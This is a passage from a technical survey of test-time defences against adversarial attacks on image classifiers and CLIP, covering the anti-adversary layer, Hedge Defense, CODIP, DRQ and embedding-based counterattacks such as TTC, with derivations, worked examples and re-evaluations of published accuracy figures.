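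The layer helps a lot against some of these attacks. Alfarra and colleagues put it in front of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, with a smaller step of 0.01, and attacked with NES, which estimates gradients from scores. After 10,000 queries, accuracy was 72.7% with the layer and 4.8% without it. Adding random noise to the input instead gave 25.5%.

However, anyone who receives scores also learns the label, so an attacker whose score-based attack fails can switch to RayS, which needs only the label. The layer may still slow the attack by forcing the attacker to make more queries, which has some value if the service limits queries or charges for them. The published tests measure accuracy after a fixed number of queries and do not show how many more an attacker would need.

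Alfarra and colleagues also offer a theorem about query cost. It concerns SimBA, an attack that picks one input value at random, tries raising and lowering it by $\varepsilon$, and keeps whichever version has the highest loss. In the theorem, the layer takes a single step of size $(1-c)\varepsilon$ along the same input value, in the opposite direction. This reduces the attacker's net step to $c\varepsilon$, and the number of rounds grows by the factor

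$$G(c) = \frac{\rho/n - L\varepsilon/2}{c\,\big(\rho/n - L\varepsilon c/2\big)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of input values, $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and $\rho$ is the gradient size at which the attack counts as finished. If the layer cancels half of each step, so that $c = 1/2$, the factor lies between 4/3 and 2. If the layer's step is at least as long as the attacker's, SimBA never succeeds, according to the theorem.

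Unlike the layer in the experiments, the layer in this theorem finds its direction without derivatives, by trying both signs, and it happens to choose the same input value as the attacker. The proof assumes that the base classifier labels the input correctly, which is the case where a pseudo-label is harmless. It also compares numbers of rounds that are sufficient for the attack to finish, but the attack may take fewer.

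A more serious problem is that the proof adds the layer's change to the attacker's stored image. The layer actually changes a temporary copy for each query and leaves the attacker's image as it was. In the linear example, suppose SimBA uses steps of 0.1 and the layer takes a single step of 0.15, so that the theorem rules out a successful attack. From $(0.3, 0.4)$, the attacker raises the second feature to 0.5. The layer adds 0.15 to the margin both before and after this change, so the attacker sees the margin fall from 0.35 to 0.25 and keeps the change. The attacker then lowers the first feature to 0.2. The true margin is now −0.1 and the defended model returns B, so the attack succeeds in two rounds.

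Several defences against score-based attacks alter the scores directly. Chen and colleagues slightly change the classifier's outputs so that the trend in the loss misleads the attacker. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) replaces the output probabilities with an optimised vector. A defence that only edits finished scores needs no input gradient, so it can mislead score-based attackers without depending on differentiability. *Counter-Samples* is closer to the anti-adversary layer and answers each query with the classifier's output for an optimised version of the input.

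### Hedge Defense

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, avoid the pseudo-label altogether. Their method, Hedge Defense, adds up the cross-entropy losses for all the classes and changes the input to make the total as large as possible:

$$x_0 = x + \varepsilon_d\,u, \qquad x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \sum_{c=1}^{K} \mathrm{CE}(x_k, c)\Big)\Big)$$

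From here on, $K$ is the number of classes again. Each entry of $u$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and the projection $\Pi$ keeps every value within $\varepsilon_d$ of the input the defence received. In the experiments, $\varepsilon_d$ was 8/255, the same as the attacker's limit, and the defence took 20 steps of 4/255, which requires 21 forward and 20 backward passes.

The defence is based on the idea that, after adversarial training, the loss for the true class should change slowly near a training image, while the losses for the other classes change quickly. If the defender attacks all the classes at once, the losses for the wrong classes should therefore rise faster than the loss for the true class.

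To see what the steps actually do, write the total loss in terms of the logits:

$$S(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K}\Big(-z_c + \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}\Big) = K\log\sum_{j} e^{z_j} - \sum_{j} z_j$$

The derivative of the logarithm is $\sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j$, which gives

$$\nabla_x S = \sum_{j=1}^{K} (K p_j - 1)\,\nabla_x z_j$$

The total therefore raises the logit of every class whose probability is above $1/K$ and lowers the rest. Suppose there are ten classes, and the predicted class has probability 0.5, the runner-up 0.3, and the other eight 0.025 each. The weights are 4 for the predicted class, 2 for the runner-up and −0.75 for each of the others. Although the method attacks every class, it mostly lowers the confidence in classes that were already unlikely.

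Wu and colleagues also describe this effect in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the classifier's prediction, which measures how far the prediction is from giving every class the same probability. Up to a constant, $S$ is $K$ times this divergence. Hedge Defense moves the input away from uncertain predictions, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this helps because attacked images tend to produce such predictions.

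### Two classes and the random start

With two classes, $2p_B - 1$ equals $-(2p_A - 1)$, and the gradient simplifies to

$$\nabla_x S = (2p_A - 1)\,\nabla_x (z_A - z_B)$$

The step increases the lead of whichever class is ahead. Without the random start, this is the same signed step that the anti-adversary layer takes. At the attacked input $(0.2, 0.5)$, $p_A$ is about 0.475 and the gradient is roughly $(-0.10, 0.05)$. With a limit of 0.1, Hedge Defense moves the input to $(0.1, 0.6)$, where the margin is −0.4 and the label is still B.

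The random start can change this. If it shifts each feature by up to 0.1 in either direction, it moves the attacked input back across the boundary one time in four. The gradient steps then move it to the clean input at $(0.3, 0.4)$. The clean input itself ends up in B only one time in sixteen.

The noise can correct an input that the attack has pushed just over the decision boundary, but it can also cause an error on one that is still just on the correct side. For example, an input with a clean margin of 0.35 still has a margin of 0.05 after the worst permitted attack, so the base classifier always labels it correctly. With the random start, the defended model mislabels it as B three times in eight.

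Wu and colleagues' experiments on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, show the first effect clearly. Random noise without any gradient steps raised accuracy under RayS from 59.69% to 71.29%, but under PGD only from 55.83% to 56.03%. RayS stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves its examples close to the boundary, while PGD keeps increasing the loss.

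### What has to differ between the classes

The gradient steps themselves can correct a label only if they raise the true class's logit faster than the predicted class's, and by enough to close the gap within the defence's limit. With two classes, the steps initially widen that gap.

Wu and colleagues explain the corrections with a one-dimensional, two-class model in which the true class's score has a much smaller gradient than the other's. They show that the defence reverses the attack in this case but makes matters worse if the true class has the larger gradient. However, the model sums the raw scores, whereas the algorithm sums softmax cross-entropies, and the two can give opposite results.

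In the linear example, suppose the logits are $z_A = 0.2m$ and $z_B = -0.8m$, where $m$ is the margin. Their difference is still $m$, and the true class, A, has the smaller gradient. The logits add up to $-0.6m$, so lowering their sum raises the margin, and one step of 0.1 from $(0.2, 0.5)$ restores $(0.3, 0.4)$. Hedge Defense as published depends only on the difference between the logits and moves the same input further into B's region.

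The explanation still fails in this case when we account for the steepness of the losses. With two classes, the gradient of the loss for A is $-p_B\nabla_x m$ and that for B is $p_A\nabla_x m$. Whenever the classifier wrongly prefers B, $p_B$ is larger than $p_A$, so the loss for the true class, A, is steeper at that point.

With a third class, Hedge Defense can correct a wrong prediction. Suppose the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.5, the true class 0.4 and an unlikely class 0.1. The weights $3p_j - 1$ are then 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7. Suppose raising one feature by 1 raises the true class's logit by 1, lowers the unlikely class's by 1 and leaves the wrong class's unchanged. The gradient of $S$ along that feature is $0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9$, so Hedge Defense raises the feature, and the true class becomes the most probable after an increase of about 0.22. The anti-adversary layer would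 lower the same feature and increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

If the 0.5 had belonged to the true class and the 0.4 to a wrong one, the same step would have made a correct prediction wrong. The defence improves accuracy only if the step helps the true class more than the other classes on most of the inputs that matter.

There is some evidence that, in adversarially trained networks, wrong labels produced by an attack are easier to change than correct ones. On the TRADES network, PGD fooled the classifier on 2,908 images and failed on 5,584. Wu and colleagues then attacked the label the network gave each perturbed image. They changed 2,889 of the 2,908 wrong labels, 1,928 of them to the correct class, but only 2,551 of the 5,584 correct labels. Distance may explain some of this gap, since an image that PGD has barely pushed over the decision boundary is easy to push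 back.

Ordinary training provides no such protection. On an ordinarily trained network, Hedge Defense raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 1.25%, and accuracy under PGD stayed at zero. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) cites the method's reliance on adversarially trained or supervised classifiers as one reason it does not carry over easily to CLIP.

### Original results and re-evaluation

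In Wu and colleagues' main result, the defence raised the accuracy of the strongest CIFAR-10 network then available from 66.16% to 72.66% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 91.10% to 90.62%. The improvement was much smaller, from 66.15% to 68.61%, when they counted an image as correct only if it withstood all nine attacks they tried. They computed all these attacks on the base classifier alone, so none of them took the defence into account.

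Part of Hedge Defense's gain against AutoAttack arose because AutoAttack's software returns the original image when it fails to fool the base classifier, so many of the "attacked" images that reached the defence were clean. Croce and colleagues measured 69.2% accuracy for one defended network with this default and 65.9% when they used the most damaging perturbation found for each image.

Wu and colleagues tested an attack aimed at the defence. At each step, the attack ran Hedge Defense, computed the gradient at the resulting image, and applied that gradient to the attacker's image. On one network, the base classifier scored 63.17% under PGD, while the defended model scored 66.38% when the attack ignored the defence and 65.78% when it targeted it. The attack used a single random start at each step, so chance affected every gradient.

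Croce and colleagues had no official code and wrote their own version of the defence. They averaged the attack's gradients over four random starts, ran a shortened five-step defence while computing the attack, and tested the results on the full 20 steps. They also reused examples made on the base classifier and counted an image as lost if either attack worked. The results cover 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and three adversarially trained networks:

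| Base classifier | Base classifier alone | With Hedge Defense, attack ignores the defence | With Hedge Defense, worst of both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues' wide network | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues' wide network | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion's smaller network | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

The middle column shows the kind of improvement that Wu and colleagues reported, but almost all of it disappears once the attacker takes the defence into account. The one remaining gain, on the smallest network, is two images in 1,000, which is within the variation between runs. Hedge Defense took 46 times as long as the base classifier to classify an image.

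## Moving the input towards every class and comparing distances

The anti-adversary layer and Hedge Defense pass the altered image back to the classifier and use the label it gives. CODIP, described by Blau, Ganz and colleagues in *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification*, instead alters the image towards each class in turn and predicts the class whose altered image is closest to the original. They had earlier published the method as TETRA in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation* (2023).

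The reasoning is that an attack barely alters an image, so an attacked photograph of a cat still looks like a cat. A small change should then be enough to make the classifier confident that the photograph shows a cat. Making it confident that the photograph shows a horse should take a larger change, because the image has to gain features of a horse.

### Thirty steps towards each class

For each class $i$, CODIP starts with no change, $T_0 = 0$, and repeats two operations 30 times:

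$$G_j = \nabla_{T}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(x+T_j,\,i) + \gamma\,\|T_j\|_2^2\Big], \qquad T_{j+1} = \Pi\Big(T_j - \alpha\,\frac{G_j}{\|G_j\|_2}\Big)$$

The second term in the brackets penalises the size of the change. The projection $\Pi$ only keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 and does not impose a limit such as 8/255 on the change. After 30 steps towards each class $i$, CODIP computes the Euclidean length of the change, $d_i = \|T_{30}\|_2$, and then predicts the class with the smallest $d_i$. With ten classes, this takes 300 gradient computations.

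Dividing by the length of the gradient makes every step the same length, $\alpha$. Blau and colleagues do this because a small gradient would otherwise stall the search. It also discards the information in the gradient's size. Without the penalty, 30 steps of 0.1 in a steady direction would cover a distance of 3.0 for every class, so the distances would contain no information about the image.

The penalty is what makes the distances differ. Its gradient, $2\gamma T$, points away from the original image and grows with distance, so each descent step tends to bring the image back. If the search converges inside the pixel range, the two gradients cancel, which gives

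$$\|T\|_2 = \frac{\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x+T,\,i)\|_2}{2\gamma}$$

The distance therefore depends on how steep the loss for class $i$ still is where the search ends, and is not the distance to the decision boundary. A class counts as close if a small change to the input lowers its loss to the flat region near zero.

In their *Supplementary Material* (2025), Blau and colleagues varied the settings on a CIFAR-10 network that Rebuffi and colleagues had adversarially trained for an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255:

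| Setting | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Base classifier alone | 87.33% | 60.77% |
| CODIP: 30 steps, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 300$ | 84.86% | 66.96% |
| $\gamma = 10$ | 34.01% | 33.84% |
| $\gamma = 1{,}000$ | 79.47% | 63.63% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 82.14% | 67.85% |
| $\alpha = 1.0$ | 73.78% | 63.78% |
| 10 steps | 70.28% | 61.67% |
| 100 steps | 84.88% | 67.01% |

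The method fails even on clean images when the penalty is weak, as would be expected if most of the searches cover nearly the same distance. Blau and colleagues also warn that an unrestrained search can turn an image into a very different example of its own class, which makes the true class seem far away.

They present the step size as something users can adjust without retraining, with larger steps favouring accuracy under attack and smaller ones favouring clean accuracy. The table supports this only over a limited range. Increasing the step size from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points and raises accuracy under attack by 0.9 points, but at 1.0 both figures are worse.

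TETRA and CODIP list the same penalty weights, although TETRA's formula uses $\gamma/2$ where CODIP's uses $\gamma$. The ImageNet values are also hard to reconcile with either formula. In one example from the supplement, CODIP changed an ImageNet photograph by 13.78 to move it to the class "mixing bowl". With the lowest weight listed for ImageNet, 3,000, the equation above would require a loss gradient of length 82,680, which is implausibly steep. The code may average the penalty over the pixels instead of summing it. For a new implementation of CODIP, tuning $\gamma$ again is safer than reusing the published values, and Blau and colleagues tuned it for each classifier.

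### When the smallest change corrects a label

For the linear classifier with margin $2x_1 - x_2$, CODIP cannot correct anything. With $\gamma = 2$ and an exact search, the distances are:

| Input | Margin | Distance to A | Distance to B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.23 | A |
| Attacked, (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.22 | 0.20 | B |

The same holds for every two-class linear classifier, as long as neither search reaches the edge of the pixel range. The losses for A and B fall in opposite directions and follow the same curve, but the class that the base classifier predicts starts at a lower loss. That class is therefore always closer, so the defended model has the same adversarial examples as the base classifier.

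CODIP can change a label only if the classifier's confidence rises faster towards one class than towards another. Suppose a classifier has one unbounded feature $u$, and the margin for A is $10u$ when $u$ is positive and $u$ when it is negative. An attacker has moved an input of class A to $u = -0.05$, where the label is B. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the search towards A crosses the boundary, where confidence in A rises quickly, and stops after 0.57. The search towards B goes 1.60 because confidence in B rises slowly. CODIP correctly predicts A because the distance towards A is shorter.

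With $\gamma = 1$ the distances are 0.32 to A and 0.22 to B, and the error remains. The stronger penalty stops both searches before confidence in A has levelled off, so the distance is now greater on the steeper side. But with $\gamma = 0.05$, CODIP would also classify a member of B at $u = -0.05$ as A. The weaker penalty helps only if inputs near the boundary usually belong to the class whose confidence rises faster.

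### Why a gradient is not enough

Blau and colleagues state that CODIP can be applied to any differentiable classifier. The algorithm needs only input gradients to run, though a gradient of exactly zero leaves the normalised step undefined. But it improves robustness only for classifiers with perceptually aligned gradients, as they acknowledge in an appendix to the TETRA paper.

A classifier has perceptually aligned gradients if its input gradients look to a person like features of the target class. Following them towards "toucan" adds recognisable toucan features. In one TETRA example, slight changes to the wing made the classifier label a photograph of a lorikeet as a toucan. Targeted PGD, which has no penalty, altered the bird far more to reach the same class. Blau and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarially trained classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients and ordinarily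 trained ones do not.

CODIP needs the property because it uses the length of a change to measure how much the picture's content has changed. The supplement gives distances for two clean ImageNet photographs. For a damselfly, the distances were 0.08 to its own class, 3.03 to dragonfly, 12.68 to necklace and 13.78 to mixing bowl. For a salt shaker, they were 0.46 to its own class, 3.60 to vase, 7.28 to sunglass and 11.78 to spoonbill. In both cases the order matches how similar the objects look.

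In an ordinarily trained network, a tiny pattern with no visible meaning can produce high confidence in almost any class. This makes the network easy to attack, and it also means that the defence can reach every class with only a small change to the input. Blau and colleagues tested CODIP on such a network for CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 95.26% to 93.04%, and accuracy under attack rose from 0.00% to between 1.10% and 1.24%, depending on the attack, although gradients were available and the algorithm ran normally. The high clean accuracy means that the distances mostly agreed with the network's own labels, and evidently they still agreed when an attacker had chosen those labels.

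This test limits the choice of base classifier more than differentiability does. Someone with an ordinarily trained network would have to replace it with an adversarially trained one before CODIP could help, and would lose clean accuracy both from the adversarial training and from the defence.

### Comparing only the likeliest classes

The computation CODIP requires grows with the number of classes, so Blau and colleagues also offer a top-$k$ version. It runs the classifier once, keeps the $k$ classes with the highest probabilities, and measures distances only for those. With $k = 20$, this cuts the computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes by a factor of 50.

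On CIFAR-100, the shortcut also improved accuracy in most tests. On one large network, full CODIP lowered clean accuracy from 69.15% to 59.83%, while the ten-class version lowered it only to 62.47%. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255, full CODIP scored 44.66% and the ten-class version 46.09%. Blau and colleagues suggest that distances to irrelevant classes are noisy, and that leaving them out prevents some mistakes.

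On the CIFAR-10 network in the table of settings, comparing only the two most likely classes gave 86.37% accuracy on clean images and 66.45% under attack, so nearly all of the benefit for this network came from choosing between the predicted class and the runner-up.

The shortlist gives the attacker another target, because CODIP can never predict a class that isn't on it. For the TETRA paper, Blau and colleagues built an attack that lowers the true class's rank among the predictions instead of only removing it from first place. On an ImageNet network with $k = 20$, ordinary PGD left the true class on the shortlist for around 60% of images, and the ranking attack lowered that share by 2.5 percentage points. They consider this loss small compared with the defence's gains. However, the test didn't measure whether the defence then picked the true class from the list, and an attack succeeds if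 either step fails.

### Decision Region Quantification

Decision Region Quantification (DRQ), which Blau and colleagues use as their main point of comparison, also examines every class but stays near the input. Schwinn, Bungert and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification*, describe three steps:

1. Calibration sets a search radius $r$, equal to the distance to the nearest point that the classifier confidently assigns to another class. For adversarially trained networks, Schwinn and colleagues skip this step and use twice the training limit, such as 16/255.
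2. Exploration looks for the point $\tilde{x}_i$ within $r$ of the input where the classifier is most confident in class $i$. It does this for every class and drops any class it cannot reach.
3. Quantification attacks each of these points within a smaller radius, $r/2$ in the experiments, and records how low the confidence in class $i$ can go.

DRQ predicts the class whose confidence holds up best:

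$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \;\min_{\|\hat{x}-\tilde{x}_i\| \le r/2} p_i(\hat{x})$$

DRQ is designed for inputs that fall in a small pocket of the wrong class. Suppose the margin for B is $0.01 - |x - 0.5|$, so that the classifier predicts B only in a narrow band around 0.5, and the input is 0.5. With $r = 0.1$, the best point for B is 0.5, where B leads by 0.01, and a best point for A is 0.6, where A leads by 0.09. After an attack of size 0.05, B trails by 0.04 at its best point and A still leads by 0.04 at its own, so DRQ predicts A. CODIP would keep the label B, because confidence in B is already highest at the input, which therefore needs no change.

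Both methods use PGD-like searches and need the same input gradients. DRQ measures how well each class withstands an attack, while CODIP measures how large a change each class requires. Blau and colleagues argue that DRQ's radius is too small to allow meaningful changes to the image. The small radius also limits how far a misleading gradient can move the image.

Schwinn and colleagues found that DRQ has to explore the predicted class as well, instead of testing the input without moving it. Otherwise an attacker can manipulate the input's distance to another class's boundary and mislead the defence. This matters for CODIP, which measures all its distances from the input that the attacker supplies. Schwinn and colleagues also rule out a top-$k$ version of DRQ under attack, since the attacker could try to make the correct class the least likely.

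They tested DRQ with four attacks from AutoAttack and two of their own, and counted the defence as failing on an image if any attack succeeded. Their own attacks average gradients over perturbed copies of the image. One perturbs the copies randomly, and the other uses a further attack to perturb them. Both look for adversarial examples that stay misclassified when the defence searches around them. On four adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the $\ell_\infty$ version of DRQ raised accuracy by 2.9 to 8.4 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose from 43.37% to 48.52%.

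On a network without adversarial training, accuracy remained at 0.00%, although AutoAttack's FAB component alone left it at 84.49%. DRQ does help such networks with ordinary disturbances. The $\ell_2$ version raised accuracy on randomly rotated CIFAR-10 images from 74.93% to 87.66%.

### Accuracy and running time

Blau and colleagues attacked several adversarially trained classifiers with AutoAttack and then applied CODIP to the resulting images. The ImageNet results use the version with 20 classes. XCiT-S is a transformer, which uses attention between parts of the image instead of convolutions.

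| Base classifier and training limit | Attack limit | Clean accuracy, before and after adding CODIP | Accuracy under attack, before and after adding CODIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 90.83% → 87.40% | 29.04% → 51.66% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 90.83% → 87.40% | 69.24% → 78.66% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 91.09% → 88.18% | 65.88% → 72.02% |
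| Wide ResNet-50-2, ImageNet, $\ell_2$ 3.0 | $\ell_2$ 3.0 | 66.91% → 63.27% | 38.27% → 53.35% |
| XCiT-S, ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 84.70% → 81.00% | 32.60% → 44.00% |

The transformer results use a different selection of test images, so they are not comparable with the other ImageNet row. On the ResNet-50, CODIP helped most against the kind of attack not used in the network's training. DRQ scored 45.37% in the first row and 77.56% in the second, with a clean accuracy of 88.79%. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, CODIP scored 72.02% under attack and DRQ scored 71.00%, but DRQ's clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher.

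CODIP is slow. On one RTX A6000 graphics card, processing one image at a time, it took 126 to 240 times as long as the base classifier on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it took 1,017 times as long on one network and 1,776 times on another. Limiting the comparison to ten classes reduced these figures to 123 and 246. On ImageNet, CODIP limited to 20 classes took 133 times as long as a plain ResNet-50.

DRQ was even slower in the same tests, taking about 1,200 to 1,500 times as long as the base classifier on CIFAR-10. These ratios depend heavily on the hardware and code. The TETRA paper, which used a different graphics card, reports ratios of 23 to 127 for its own method on CIFAR-10 and 117 to 290 for DRQ.

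### Attacks that never met the defence

The main weakness of this evidence is that AutoAttack targeted only the base classifier, not the full method with CODIP. Blau and colleagues justify this by saying that attacks on the full method are computationally impossible. Appendix C of their supplement covers a white-box attack, but the headline results do not come from it.

These attacks take a lot of computation, but "impossible" is too strong. Schwinn and colleagues attacked the whole of DRQ, which is the slower method in both sets of timings. An attacker of CODIP also doesn't need all the distances, because making one wrong class closer than the true one is enough. That takes two 30-step searches, whether there are ten classes or a thousand. A 100-step attack would then need 6,000 gradient computations per image, plus the computation for differentiating through the searches. For comparison,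 Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries.

Hedge Defense's gains looked similar to some of CODIP's until Croce and colleagues attacked the defended model. If Blau and colleagues kept AutoAttack's default of returning the original image after a failed attack, that also makes their figures too high.

They also tested CODIP against three attacks that transfer images from other networks, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255. It raised accuracy on two ImageNet classifiers by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. These attacks had lowered accuracy less than AutoAttack had, but CODIP also recovered a smaller share of the loss, between 7% and 17%, compared with about half for the Wide ResNet-50-2 in the table under AutoAttack. The comparison is rough because the test images and limits differ, but it suggests that CODIP works best on images fitted closely to the base classifier's own decision boundary. An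 attacker who knows about the defence has no reason to use such images.

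## Moving an image away from its own embedding in CLIP models

The anti-adversary layer, Hedge Defense and CODIP compute their changes to the image from the scores of a fixed set of classes. CLIP has no fixed classes, because the user names them in words when classifying an image. Several recent defences for CLIP therefore use only the image's embedding.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which turn images and text into vectors of the same length. Its developers trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and captions, so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. CLIP picks the class description whose embedding is closest to the image's. For an image $x$ and a description $t_i$, it measures closeness by the cosine similarity

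$$s_i(x) = \frac{f(x)^\top g(t_i)}{\|f(x)\|_2\,\|g(t_i)\|_2}$$

CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned constant to get logits, then applies a softmax to get probabilities. The text embeddings do not depend on the image, so both attacker and defender can get an input gradient by differentiating through the image encoder alone.

CLIP is easy to attack. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) attacked it with ten PGD steps and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 1/255, an eighth of the standard CIFAR-10 limit. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.69% to 1.15%.

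### Test-Time Counterattack

The defence that Xing and colleagues propose, Test-Time Counterattack (TTC), looks for a change $\delta$ that moves the embedding as far as possible from that of the received image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_d} \; \| f(x+\delta) - f(x) \|_2$$

The limit $\varepsilon_d$ is 4/255. The objective contains no label or text, so the altered image is the same whichever classes the user chooses.

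TTC runs PGD on this objective. The squared distance has the gradient

$$\nabla_\delta \| f(x+\delta) - f(x) \|_2^2 = 2\,J(x+\delta)^\top \big( f(x+\delta) - f(x) \big)$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. At $\delta = 0$ the difference in brackets is zero, and so is the gradient, however smooth the encoder may be. TTC therefore has to start from random noise $n$. For small noise the gradient is then about $2J^\top J n$, which favours the pixel changes that affect the embedding most. The noise decides whether the image moves forwards or backwards along them.

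At the default settings of the released code, *CLIP-Test-time-Counterattacks* (2025), TTC adds noise drawn uniformly between −4/255 and 4/255, then takes two signed steps of 1/255. The final change is a weighted average of the perturbations after zero, one and two steps. The weights are proportional to $e^{2j}$ after step $j$, which gives about 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%.

The gradient steps are small compared with the noise, but they account for nearly all of the defence's benefit. On attacked ImageNet images, Xing and colleagues measured 1.77% accuracy with the noise alone and 38.41% with TTC.

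### Why moving away need not mean moving back

Suppose embeddings lie on a circle, with the description of class A at 0° and that of class B at 60°. CLIP predicts A below 30° and B above it. An attack moves the embedding of a clean image of A from 20° to 35°, so CLIP predicts B. If the defence can move the embedding by 15°, it can reach 20°, which restores the correct label, or 50°, which leaves the wrong one. Both are equally far from 35°, so the objective has the same value at each.

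The same change can make the model misclassify a clean image. A 15° move from 20° ends at either 5°, where the label is still A, or 35°, where it is B.

Xing and colleagues suggest that an attack traps an image in a "toxic surrounding" and that the encoder is expressive enough to get it out. This doesn't explain why an image that gets out should end up in the right class. One possible reason is that the attack has already moved the embedding about as far as it easily goes in the harmful direction, which would leave more room to move back. Moving the image does often help on ImageNet, where TTC's 38.41% accuracy is nearly two-thirds of CLIP's accuracy on clean images.

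### The rule for clean images

To limit the damage to clean images, TTC first measures how much the random noise moves the embedding:

$$\tau = \frac{\| f(x+n) - f(x) \|_2}{\| f(x) \|_2}$$

TTC counterattacks only if $\tau$ is below 0.2. Otherwise, it skips the gradient steps and classifies the image with the noise still added. This rule relies on an effect that Xing and colleagues call false stability. In their samples of 100 images per dataset, small noise moved the embeddings of PGD-attacked images less than those of clean ones.

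Their explanation is that PGD follows the direction to which the encoder responds most, while random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. But random noise has only a tiny component in any particular direction, whether the image is clean or attacked. The argument therefore doesn't show that the encoder is less sensitive at the attacked image, and only the measurements support the rule. In their earlier work on Hedge Defense, Wu and colleagues found the opposite, that small noise affects attacked images more.

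The threshold trades clean accuracy against accuracy under attack. These averages cover 16 datasets, with an attack limit of 1/255:

| Threshold for $\tau$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.63% | 4.56% |
| 0.10 | 61.46% | 18.14% |
| 0.15 | 61.00% | 31.84% |
| 0.20 (default) | 59.75% | 39.17% |
| 0.30 | 54.18% | 43.89% |
| 0.40 | 47.75% | 44.52% |

One threshold does not suit every dataset. On clean CIFAR-10 images, TTC and plain noise both score 81.18%, which suggests the rule stopped the counterattack on nearly all of them. It also stopped many useful counterattacks, since raising the threshold to 0.40 increased CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 28.75% to 52.36%. On ImageNet, accuracy on clean images falls from 59.69% to 49.39% with the default threshold.

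### TTC's main results

Over the 16 datasets, TTC raised CLIP's average accuracy under attack from 2.70% to 39.17% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.51% to 59.75%. Averaging over crops and flips gave 33.28% under attack and did not reduce clean accuracy, but results varied widely between runs. Hedge Defense reached 13.81% and the anti-adversary layer 12.01%.

Xing and colleagues increased the number of counterattack steps from two to five for attacks with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Average accuracy under attack was 20.63%, compared with 0.09% for undefended CLIP, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 34.00%. Brahma and Biswas (2026) object that a user who doesn't know the attacker's limit cannot choose the number of steps this way. Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps when the attack is unknown.

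TTC also needs an encoder whose embedding is sensitive to pixel changes, unlike CODIP, which helps only adversarially trained classifiers. TTC added just 2.52 and 2.05 percentage points on two versions of CLIP with supervised adversarial fine-tuning. This training makes the embedding much less sensitive, so a counterattack within 4/255 cannot move it far. TTC raised accuracy from 20.00% to 33.85% on FARE, a version of CLIP whose adversarial fine-tuning uses no labels and preserves more of this sensitivity.

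### Wider searches and more views

Directional Orthogonal Counterattack (DOC), the method of *Diversifying Counterattacks*, keeps TTC's objective and changes the search. It scales the gradient to a unit vector $\hat g$, draws a random vector, and removes the part of it that lies along $\hat g$ to get a unit vector $r^\perp$ at right angles. It then updates the perturbation with

$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,(\hat g + \lambda\, r^\perp), \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_t)\big)$$

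The random component widens the search, and the momentum term $m_t$ carries over part of each earlier direction. Neither contains information about the true class, so DOC can still move an embedding in the wrong direction.

DOC also replaces TTC's on-off rule with a gradual one. It computes a score $\hat\tau$, equal to one minus the average cosine similarity between the image's embedding and those of several noisy copies, and multiplies the counterattack by

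$$w = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\gamma(\tau_0 - \hat\tau)\big)$$

where $\tau_0$ is a threshold and $\gamma$ sets how sharp the transition is. According to the paper's text, a low score indicates a clean image. The formula, however, applies the strongest counterattack to images with low scores, which agrees with TTC's finding that attacked images are unusually stable. Anyone implementing DOC from the paper should follow the formula.

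Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, attribute TTC's weakness under strong attacks to its on-off rule and its use of the corrupted image as the only reference point. Their method, Multi-view guided Adaptive Counterattack (MAC), guides the counterattack with several altered views of the image. Their supplement lists these alterations as rotations of up to 5°, shifts of up to 4%, slight rescaling, and random blur, noise and colour changes. MAC then takes four steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255.

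### Matching the correction to the image

FPT-Noise, a defence from 2025, makes the strength of its noise depend on the image. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, go further and drop the input gradient altogether. They measure how far weak noise and stronger noise move an image's embedding, $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$, and use the relative increase to choose a noise level for the correction:

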